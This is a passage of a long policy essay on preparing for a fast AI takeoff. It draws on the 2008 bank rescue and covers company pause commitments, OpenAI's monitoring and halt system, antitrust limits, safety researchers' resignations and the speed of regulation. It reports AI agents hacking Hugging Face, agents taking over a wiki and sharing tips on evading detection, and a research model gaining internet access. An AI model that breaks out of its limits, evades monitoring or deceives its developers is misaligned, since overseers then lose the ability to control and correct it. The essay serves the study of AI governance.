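In mid-September the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Fed rescued the insurer AIG, and investors withdrew about $200 billion from funds that many had considered as safe as cash. On the night of 17 September, Treasury and Fed staff reviewed options they knew from the spring. The next day Paulson and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for money to buy bad assets, and on 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for a $700 billion fund. The House voted it down on 29 September, and American shares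 lost more than $1 trillion that day. On 3 October the House passed an amended version.

Paulson preferred buying assets because he disliked the government owning banks. Jester and colleagues had doubts about his plan and wanted the law to allow alternatives. The final text let the Treasury buy mortgages and related securities, but also "any other financial instrument" that the secretary, after consulting the head of the Fed, considered necessary for stability. Bank shares are financial instruments, so the law let the Treasury buy them, a power Congress would probably have refused if Paulson had asked for it openly. Swagel thinks that not one House Republican would have voted for it.

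### Ten days to a different plan

The Dow Jones stock index fell 18 percent in the week after the law passed, and the Treasury quickly saw that buying assets would take too long. Banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, each with its own pool of loans. The Treasury might have held the first auction in early December, for a few hundred million dollars, and later ones might have reached $5 billion or $10 billion a month. Even at $10 billion a month, spending $250 billion would have taken more than two years.

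Buying shares was much simpler, because the Treasury could offer every bank the same contract. Each dollar of new capital could also support $8 to $12 of lending, whereas a dollar spent on assets bought a dollar of assets. Staff finished the terms in four days, and on 13 October the nine largest banks accepted them. In November Paulson announced that he would not buy the assets. By late January the Treasury had put $194.2 billion into 317 institutions.

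The memo deserves only limited credit for this. It listed the option that worked, but included no contract, price or procedure for it. Many outside economists were also calling for capital injections, and Britain announced its own on 8 October. The memo probably saved a few days of argument in September, when days mattered a great deal.

The episode also doesn't show that a plan can outlast its author's access, because both authors still had theirs. Swagel was still at the Treasury, and Kashkari ran the rescue fund. Swagel briefly mentions a better example. In October 2007, Treasury staff worked out a way to prevent foreclosures by subsidizing interest rates, but it had no chance in Congress. The Obama administration adopted a refined version in March 2009, after Swagel had left. The plan survived a change of party and president, though staff who stayed on may have carried the idea over,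 and Swagel has an interest in claiming the credit.

### What makes a plan usable

The rescue suggests that a plan for a crisis needs five things:

1. a trigger that people will recognize in time;
2. a named person who will act on it;
3. legal authority to act;
4. a procedure that people have rehearsed; and
5. a reason to comply even if rivals don't.

In April 2008, the Treasury had someone to act, Paulson, but no trigger, because Congress wouldn't move until the financial system had nearly collapsed. Paulson and Bernanke then had to say in public how bad things were, and Swagel suspects that this frightened people into spending less.

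Getting legal authority took fifteen days. The government moved faster with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies, because it already had the authority. Congress had strengthened their regulator's powers on 30 July, and the regulator took control of both companies on 7 September without another vote. Swagel advises that when academics write that a government should "force" somebody to do something, their next sentence should cite the relevant section of the law, a practice that would improve many plans for AI.

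A rehearsal might have helped most. If the Treasury had tried in May to design an auction for even fifty securities, it would have learned then, rather than in October, how slow the process was.

The banks also needed a reason to take part, since the Treasury couldn't force them, and any bank that took the money alone would have looked weak. The Treasury therefore offered generous terms, including a 5 percent dividend for the first five years and no voting rights for the government, and brought in the nine largest banks on the same day. An equivalent for AI is harder to find, because an AI company that stops training loses ground to its competitors, whereas a bank that complied received billions of dollars.

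### Four levels of political will

The right plan also depends on how many powerful people are willing to act. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorted plans by how much political will they need. Plan A assumes a strong international agreement, which might slow AI down for about a decade. Under Plan B, the US government treats extra time for American companies as a top national security priority, which might give them one to three years. Plan C needs only a leading company willing to use its lead for safety, and that lead might be a few months. In Plan D, the company is not willing, and ten to thirty worried employees do what they can, much like the ten in Shlegeris's scenario.

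The Treasury's memo covered only one level of political will, with four options for a Congress willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars and none for a Congress that refused. But political will can change quickly. What was unimaginable in April 2008 became law that October. People preparing for an AI crisis therefore have reason to write a plan for each level, because ten employees can't use a draft treaty and a president who is suddenly ready to act needs more than a list of cheap safety measures.

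### If-then commitments at Anthropic

Most of what AI companies have prepared belongs to Plan C. Holden Karnofsky helped to develop what he calls if-then commitments. If a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon, the company must have certain protections in place or pause until it does. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Karnofsky never thought company promises would be enough. In his announcement *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he focused on finding early warning signs and wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules.

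Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar ones within months. Anthropic's policy partly worked. In May 2025 the company activated the stricter safeguards the policy required for more capable models, including programs that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with making the company develop these safeguards.

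The triggers worked less well. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and by the time such a study ends, stronger models are available. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but found that because it was uncertain, it had only a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act. In a fast takeoff, a study that takes months would be even less useful.

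The company also had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a line, because doing so could oblige it to take very expensive measures or pause. Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this incentive was part of the case for changing the policy.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A board member wrote that the company preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, led the rewrite.

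Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises delays in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up research. If Anthropic clearly has a significant lead, it will delay for as long as it needs to contain catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. The policy makes no such promise for a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is quite possibly the most likely case and the one in which a pause would have the greatest downside.

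Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. The old policy already had an escape clause. At first it applied only to an extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer, but Anthropic later widened it to cover any rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break. But they also point out that the world lost a credible signal of serious danger, because a company that publishes an alarming report and carries on will not get the same reaction as one that stops.

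Publishing the change before any crisis was better than abandoning the pause during one, but it still shows how poorly a plan lasts when the people it restrains can rewrite it. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's trust. Anthropic's list of versions shows three more revisions by the end of May.

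### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had promised less about pausing, but in 2026 it paused twice. After its models hacked Hugging Face that summer, it stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then resumed each kind of work as it became safe. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

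The same announcement described a rule for future alarms. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems to investigate. If those systems find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

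This rule deals with doubt better than thresholds for dangerous knowledge do, because the people on call don't have to prove that anything is wrong before they stop. It also nearly meets the first four requirements. It has a trigger, people to act on it and a procedure, and OpenAI needs nobody's permission to stop its own computers. But the named people are employees, and their superiors could presumably overrule them.

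From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The measures it took in August evidently weren't sufficient, but the company was still willing to accept the disruption of a second pause. By November it had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

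Most of the delay comes before the 35-second halt. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to decide. It could therefore take up to an hour for anybody to give the order, about a hundred times as long as the halt.

OpenAI's August pause also shows that a company will sometimes stop when its rivals don't. Anthropic carried on, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays", and its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. But the two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and both dealt with security failures that could have led to lawsuits or government action against OpenAI. They are weak evidence that it would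 stop for six months over a danger mostly to other people.

### Would a joint pause be legal?

If the leading companies paused together, none would fall behind the others. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman said that companies need not wait for one to work on safety.

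On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit may well fail, because executives who say similar things in public haven't necessarily agreed to anything. But companies that lose such cases pay three times the damages, so even a weak case gives their lawyers a reason to discourage further talks about a slowdown. The suit might also make conditional promises riskier. If two companies each publish a policy of delaying when the other does, a plaintiff could describe them as an offer and an acceptance.

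In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the relevant question opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a good precedent in 2014 with a short statement that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Guidance like this doesn't need an act of Congress, and it gives companies less cover for fixing prices than a broad exemption would.

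But guidance covers only what regulators intend to do, and the plaintiffs in September were private subscribers, who can sue regardless of what regulators think. (Congress added a formal exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks in 2015.) Exchanging test results is also much easier to defend than agreeing to stop training.

The Defense Production Act may offer something stronger. It lets companies cooperate under a government-approved voluntary agreement and gives them a defence if somebody sues. The government used this power for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic, but the agreement took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared an emergency, and a delay that long would use up most of a six-month takeoff. Officials could draft an agreement for AI now and hold it in reserve, though a court might doubt that a law meant to increase production also covers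 a promise to stop.

### Stale plans and better planners

Plans go out of date, and detailed plans do so fastest. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist. For example, a treaty that limits computing power becomes less effective if developers learn to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power.

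Some parts of a plan last longer than others. The memo's $500 billion figure was out of date within six months, but its list of options was still good. In the rescue law, the phrase "any other financial instrument" mattered more than the pages about mortgages, because it let the Treasury change its plan. But broad powers carry their own danger. The Treasury's first draft would have barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions, and Congress responded with several layers of oversight. An emergency law for AI could place similar power in the hands of the small group that people worry about, so it would need an expiry date and somebody outside the group to review its use.

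Another objection is that AI will soon write better plans than people can. But even if AI could write a better memo in an hour during a takeoff than Kashkari and Swagel wrote in two months, that speed would have saved very little time in 2008. Writing down the options was the quick part, and Congress still had to pass a law and the banks still had to accept the terms. Also, if the company's leaders are worried that its AI is deceiving people, they can't safely ask that AI whether to switch it off. So it makes sense to do the slow human work now and leave much of the drafting until later.

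Fast AI drafting weakens the claim that a good plan can replace access to a leader. If the leader can get a hundred competent plans in a morning, one prepared in advance no longer stands out for being ready. The leader has to choose among them, and will probably ask someone they already trust.

### Promises that nobody has to keep

A voluntary plan can also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Some people may have taken jobs there, or put less effort into getting laws passed, because they believed the company would pause.

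Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law forcing a dangerous project to stop has a 30 percent chance of passing. The company running the project then promises to stop voluntarily, some legislators feel less urgency, and the law's chance falls to 20 percent. If the company has a 10 percent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that something stops the project is now 28 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), down from 30. The promise helps only if the company's chance of keeping it is above 12.5 percent.

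Voluntary company policies may have become a basis for binding rules. Anthropic says that policies like its own helped to inform laws in California, New York and the European Union, and Williams and Freund agree that these policies served as a foundation for regulation. California's law also requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, but a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

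## Leaving the companies and pressing from outside

An employee who thinks a company's safety plan has become too weak can stay and argue, or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these choices voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He described loyalty as an attachment that makes people slower to leave, which gives their arguments more time to work. He thought exit could weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and complain the most, are often the first to leave. But the possibility of exit also strengthens voice, because managers can safely ignore complaints from people who will never leave.

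Hirschman saw a further difficulty that fits AI closely. Unlike the owner of a bad car, who can get rid of it, a member of an organization that endangers everybody is still in danger after leaving. This gives members a reason to stay for as long as they have any influence, and the reason seems more convincing the worse the organization becomes. Hirschman had in mind officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign from President Johnson's administration. Their colleagues accepted them as the resident doubters, knew in advance what they would say, and carried on as before.

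### What giving up shares proves

A warning is more credible if the person giving it loses something by doing so. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios that he quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he criticized OpenAI too.

Suppose half the people who warn about AI mean it and half are exaggerating. If everyone in both groups would write an anxious blog post, a reader learns nothing from the post about whether its writer is sincere. But if 10 percent of the sincere people would give up their shares and only 1 percent of the exaggerators would, someone who gives them up is about 91 percent likely to be sincere.

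Sincere people can still be wrong. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) accepts that Coxon acted in good faith, but thinks many people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, have lost touch with how AI looks to everyone else. Lambert considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously. Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic. He said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared what the pressure to race would lead to later.

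Leaving also ends the access that made the person worth listening to. A former employee can't run the next model, read the internal messages about it or speak at the meeting where the company decides what to do. Their knowledge goes out of date too, and very quickly in a fast takeoff. They can still describe the company's culture and how its leaders behave under pressure, but probably not what its newest system can do.

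### Six weeks in 2026

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team around the end of August to join the evaluator METR. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Benton thought slowing AI down was technically feasible but lacked political will, and doubted that the will would appear while only the companies could see what their best systems were doing. Benton also wrote that an intelligence explosion could happen "without the public ever knowing".

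Coxon announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, mostly at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, rather than fake. Coxon also said that private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

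Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him but stayed in the job. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and personally put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that more senior employees were more worried (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

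These two made Coxon's warning much harder to dismiss. A company could have said that a researcher who left after four months hadn't understood its work, but it could hardly say that about the person leading the work. They also had something to lose by speaking, since they still worked at Anthropic and it was about to sell shares to the public. Benton, who had reported to Hubinger, vouched for his sincerity, noting that he had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in it.

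That Saturday, 12 September, the heads of four leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay at 10 a.m. Washington time, and Elon Musk agreed an hour later, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's and the right to publish their findings without its editorial control. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

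David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, made his resignation public at the start of October after three and a half years at the company. He wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough", and he wanted them to be as rigorous as a nuclear plant (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI looks for problems after release and then improves its safeguards, which Robinson said "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He thought the failures were getting bigger as the systems improved. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

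### What the resignations caused

Only thin evidence suggests that one resignation made four companies call for a slowdown in four days, because much else was happening at the time. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, adds that researchers later found an earlier episode OpenAI had kept quiet about, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the wiki to swap tips on evading detection.

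In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been improving drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face incident showed what a badly aligned swarm of agents might do with greater abilities. Neither reason was that someone had resigned. He says he became convinced over several months. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had already signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI had paused some of its training in August.

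Lambert thinks earlier warnings failed to catch on because conditions weren't right, and that the incidents and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had changed that by September. An exclusive Wall Street Journal story, which Coxon arranged beforehand, also helped the launch, as did Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Politicians had their own reasons to respond, because elections were less than two months away and data centers were already unpopular. Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have seen a public commitment to safety as their only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms.

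Other departures support Lambert, because they suggest that resigning is not enough by itself. Benton had left the same company less than two weeks earlier and drew a much smaller reaction. Gizmodo lists many people who have left OpenAI's safety teams or lost their team there since 2024, and none of those departures led four chief executives to call for a slowdown.

Some effects are easier to establish. Hubinger and Marks were replying to Coxon, and Benton says he published his essay when he did because of the resignation. Coxon therefore got at least three informed people to tell the public more that week than they otherwise would have. He probably also affected when Amodei published, though Amodei is unlikely to have begun a 3,800-word essay containing a new company commitment only on the Tuesday night.

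The companies changed their behavior less than the headlines suggested. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. OpenAI had begun training a model on 28 August that it described as significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. Its second pause, in late September, followed a security failure, so little of it can be credited to the resignations. The best candidate for a lasting result is the outside evaluators, who had started work at Anthropic by November.

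### Bengio's appeal to leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, asked safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier companies (*Bengio*, 2026). He addressed people he had trained or who had learned from his work, and began with his own mistake. For years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he didn't want to believe that his life's work could do harm. He told himself that the danger was remote and that others would fix it in time, until ChatGPT changed his mind.

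Bengio says he isn't judging those who stay. He grants that they have real reasons, above all that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public for doing good. But he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of releasing the next model. He accepts that chief executives face real pressure from shareholders and competitors, but he rejects their conclusion that their own company or country has to build the technology first because nobody else would use it responsibly. He thinks no company or country is ready to build it safely.

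He also quotes Coxon, who describes people inside the companies as accepting that the race is happening and focusing on making their own work as safe as they can, even if they think there is a decent chance that everything gets out of control. This is close to what Hirschman saw in Johnson's officials. Each person's decision to stay is reasonable if the race can't be stopped, but together they supply the labour that keeps it going.

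Bengio's alternative is less about outside pressure than the title suggests. He doubts that governments will regulate enough in time, and he wants people to join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. But if the companies are as close to dangerous systems as he fears, a safer design that arrives two years later may be too late unless somebody slows them down, and he himself says that LawZero lacks time.

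His argument is much stronger for some employees than for others. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so he gave up access to work he thought was dangerous. Someone who tests whether a new model deceives its users gives up more, and the company may replace them with someone who worries less or someone just as careful. When OpenAI's head of safety systems left, Saachi Jain took over the post and later announced that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't meet the company's standard.

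### Replies from people who stayed

In November, Amodei (2026) defended staying at the frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers train, test and hold back their models. Like Karnofsky, he thinks a careful company at the front can get others to copy it, and he gives an example from hiring. When candidates say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

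The outside evaluators look like an example, since Altman promised to match them within days, but both companies were under intense public pressure at the time. The mechanism also relies on exit more than Amodei's conclusion suggests, because candidates can influence a company this way only if they are willing to go somewhere else.

Amodei admits the approach's main weakness, that it works best for the company in the lead, and being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for safety, and would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders would have to trust him to recognize that moment. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), Karpf had already objected to giving him that much power, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown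 benefits whoever is ahead, even if they sincerely want it for other reasons.

One safety researcher at a large AI company argues that public statements are a tiny part of the job, and that speaking out can make executives see the whole safety team as troublemakers just when it needs their help. A frank internal memo might do more. The researcher also doubts that a mass resignation would hurt the company much, because the company could present a lot of its ordinary product work, such as getting models to follow vague instructions, to legislators as alignment research.

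Critics answer that the safety team's presence reassures the public, so its members shouldn't stay if they have to keep quiet about how dangerous they think the race is. A former OpenAI employee recalls being afraid to speak even while roughly indifferent to losing the job, and suggests looking for honest statements that a company couldn't punish without looking unjust.

Hubinger did roughly what those critics ask for without resigning, which suggests that employees don't always have to choose between staying silent and leaving. But he is senior, and his company's own chief executive talks about catastrophe. A junior engineer at a firm whose leaders dislike the subject would take a much bigger risk.

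### How fast the law can move

Outside pressure means influence through law, publicity, elections, courts, independent audits or withheld labour. If a takeoff lasts six months, this pressure has to work within weeks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury. That is quick enough to be useful, but companies have a lot of room to decide that nothing reportable has happened. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is hurt, and a model deceiving its developers counts only in some circumstances. Developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. In a six-month takeoff, officials would get about two summaries, and the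 law gives them no power to halt the project.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and cuts the deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It too requires published frameworks. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, but the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fine is therefore less than 0.2 percent of their annual revenue and would not deter a company that believed it was weeks from superintelligence.

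The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Hugging Face case gives some idea of how fast the Commission moves. OpenAI disclosed the hack in July, the Commission had reportedly sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October, and on 4 December Reuters relayed a report that it planned to open formal investigations that month. Reaching the start of an investigation therefore took about five months, though the Commission had its new powers for only four of them. Some lawyers also argue that the law exempts research, which would leave internal testing outside the Commission's powers. And a company that uses its best model only internally has no European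 sales of that model to lose.

Audits range from useless to quite promising. An Illinois law will require independent audits once a year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If a takeoff lasts six months, there is an even chance that it starts and ends between two audits. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) describes embedded evaluators at Anthropic who have offices, badges and company laptops. Evaluators with that kind of access might notice a takeoff within days. They can publish what they find but can't stop a training run, and a company that invited them voluntarily can ask them to leave.

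Amodei takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the largest banks. Banking also shows the idea's limits. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved warnings against it. They had seen many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them. Customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The authorities needed years to write the rules and many months to press for changes, but hardly any time to use their existing power to close the bank.

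| Pressure | How quickly it acts | Could it bind a company moving in weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No, it only informs officials |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Report within 72 hours | No, and the fine is tiny |
| EU powers | About five months to a planned investigation | Only if it needs to sell the model in Europe |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Once a year | No |
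| Embedded evaluators | Days | No, but they can warn the public |
| Publicity | Four days in September 2026 | Only if its leaders give in |
| Emergency powers already in law | Days | Yes, if an official uses them |

The last row includes the export controls that led Anthropic to take models offline in June 2026. The controls stopped people from using the models. Nobody has tested whether such an order would also stop a company from training one. Still, the controls suggest that people who want the law to matter in a fast takeoff should work less on reports and fines and more on giving a named official the power to order a halt the same day, with a quick outside review afterwards.

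Elections are a slower threat with fixed dates. Candidates who back AI regulation did well in the November 2026 midterms, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026). Those who won take their seats in January 2027, and the next national election is in November 2028. A takeoff that begins next spring could be over more than a year before then.

### Witnesses and threats

The power to order a halt is useless to an official who doesn't know anything is wrong. SB 53 relies heavily on companies to report their own incidents, and only insiders can tell whether a company has left something out. METR could investigate the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI gave it access, and it depended on a contact at OpenAI whom the company later fired. People like Benton, who know the work from the inside, make an evaluator harder to mislead, at least until their knowledge goes out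 of date.

The protection for such witnesses is incomplete. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. It probably wouldn't have covered Coxon, who worked on pretraining and spoke out publicly online. In a secret project run by a few trusted people, most of those who know what is happening may be engineers like him. Extending the protection to everyone who works on a frontier model would be an easy improvement, and a company would find it hard to object in public.

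Insiders also need outside pressure. Suppose a safety team proposes a measure that would cost $100 million, and the only argument for it is that it's right. An executive may well refuse. If refusing carries a 10 percent chance of a scandal or a new law that would cost the company $2 billion, the expected cost of refusing is $200 million, and the team can win the argument on commercial grounds. This works only if the threat depends on what the company does. If the law will pass regardless, or has no chance of passing, the executive gains nothing by agreeing.

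In September 2026, outside pressure briefly gave people inside OpenAI and Anthropic a much better case for the outside evaluators they had been asking for. Members of Congress were begging the speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, dared the two companies to slow down without waiting for the government. The people inside still had to have the proposal ready and know whom to give it to.

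What Coxon, Hubinger and Benton did is the best argument against either everybody leaving or everybody staying. Coxon drew attention, Hubinger confirmed that the warning accurately described what people at Anthropic believed, and Benton went to the organization that might check. The public would have learned less if all three had stayed quiet in their jobs, but if all three had left a year earlier, nobody with current knowledge would have been there to say that Coxon was right.

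Deciding when to resign is harder, because an employee can do it only once. Resigning probably has the most effect when they have just seen something alarming. But someone who waits for the takeoff may find that the company has moved the important work to a group whose work they can't see, or that no colleague dares to back them up. Someone who intends to leave in protest should therefore find out in advance who else would confirm what they say.

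## Whether seeking influence speeds the race and concentrates power

An engineer who stays at an AI company to influence its decisions usually keeps making its next model stronger, which they would stop doing if they resigned. The harm from that work occurs whether or not anybody listens to the engineer. Critics who call inside influence weak or corrupting also object that seeking it speeds up AI development, helps create the concentration of power that the strategy assumes, and lets a few unelected advisers bypass everybody else. These three objections could hold even if inside influence is neither weak nor corrupting.

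### One careful company after another

People who worried about AI have repeatedly decided they needed a leading company of their own, and each time they added another competitor. Shane Legg, who helped found DeepMind in 2010, already considered AI a threat to human survival. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The following year Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, he would rather Google didn't get there first, and they founded OpenAI with several others. Some of OpenAI's staff came to distrust its leaders and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023.

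*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes the same reasoning within one company. Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until around the end of August 2026, and came to lead a team that built research infrastructure. Someone who believes that Anthropic will handle AI better than its competitors has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and any precaution that might lose it the lead starts to look harmful. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and later came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) as desirable. Anthropic also loosened its safety policies, including its promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026.

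Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race considerably. It advanced the frontier itself, Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of its models, and OpenAI and Google came under pressure to concentrate on self-improvement. Zarkesh doesn't estimate how many months this shortened the race by, and even an insider could only guess. Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit in the letter, most recently for delaying its next large pretraining run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

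On 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the center also objected to Anthropic pitching self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. Careful people could speed up a race through a company's reputation, without doing any capabilities research. If their presence makes the company look responsible, the company can hire more people and raise more money.

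But the signatories don't agree about speed. They include Nate Soares, who wants nobody to build superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and presumably doesn't object if Anthropic speeds up its development. In a statement that Constantin quotes, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center and has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, said they are united by fear of a company that has convinced itself the world is better off if it dominates. The statement is therefore better evidence that people distrust a self-appointed careful leader than that Anthropic has accelerated AI development.

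Amodei answers the charge of speeding up the race by arguing that many organizations can build powerful AI, so staying out wouldn't prevent it, whereas a careful company can get the others to copy its practices. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Anthropic's experience in 2022 supports him. It had a working version of its model Claude that summer and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race, but the race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.

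If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would presumably lead today, perhaps by a wider margin, with several of Anthropic's founders still at OpenAI. A longer lead would give those leaders room to pause if they wanted to, but it would also leave even fewer people in charge.

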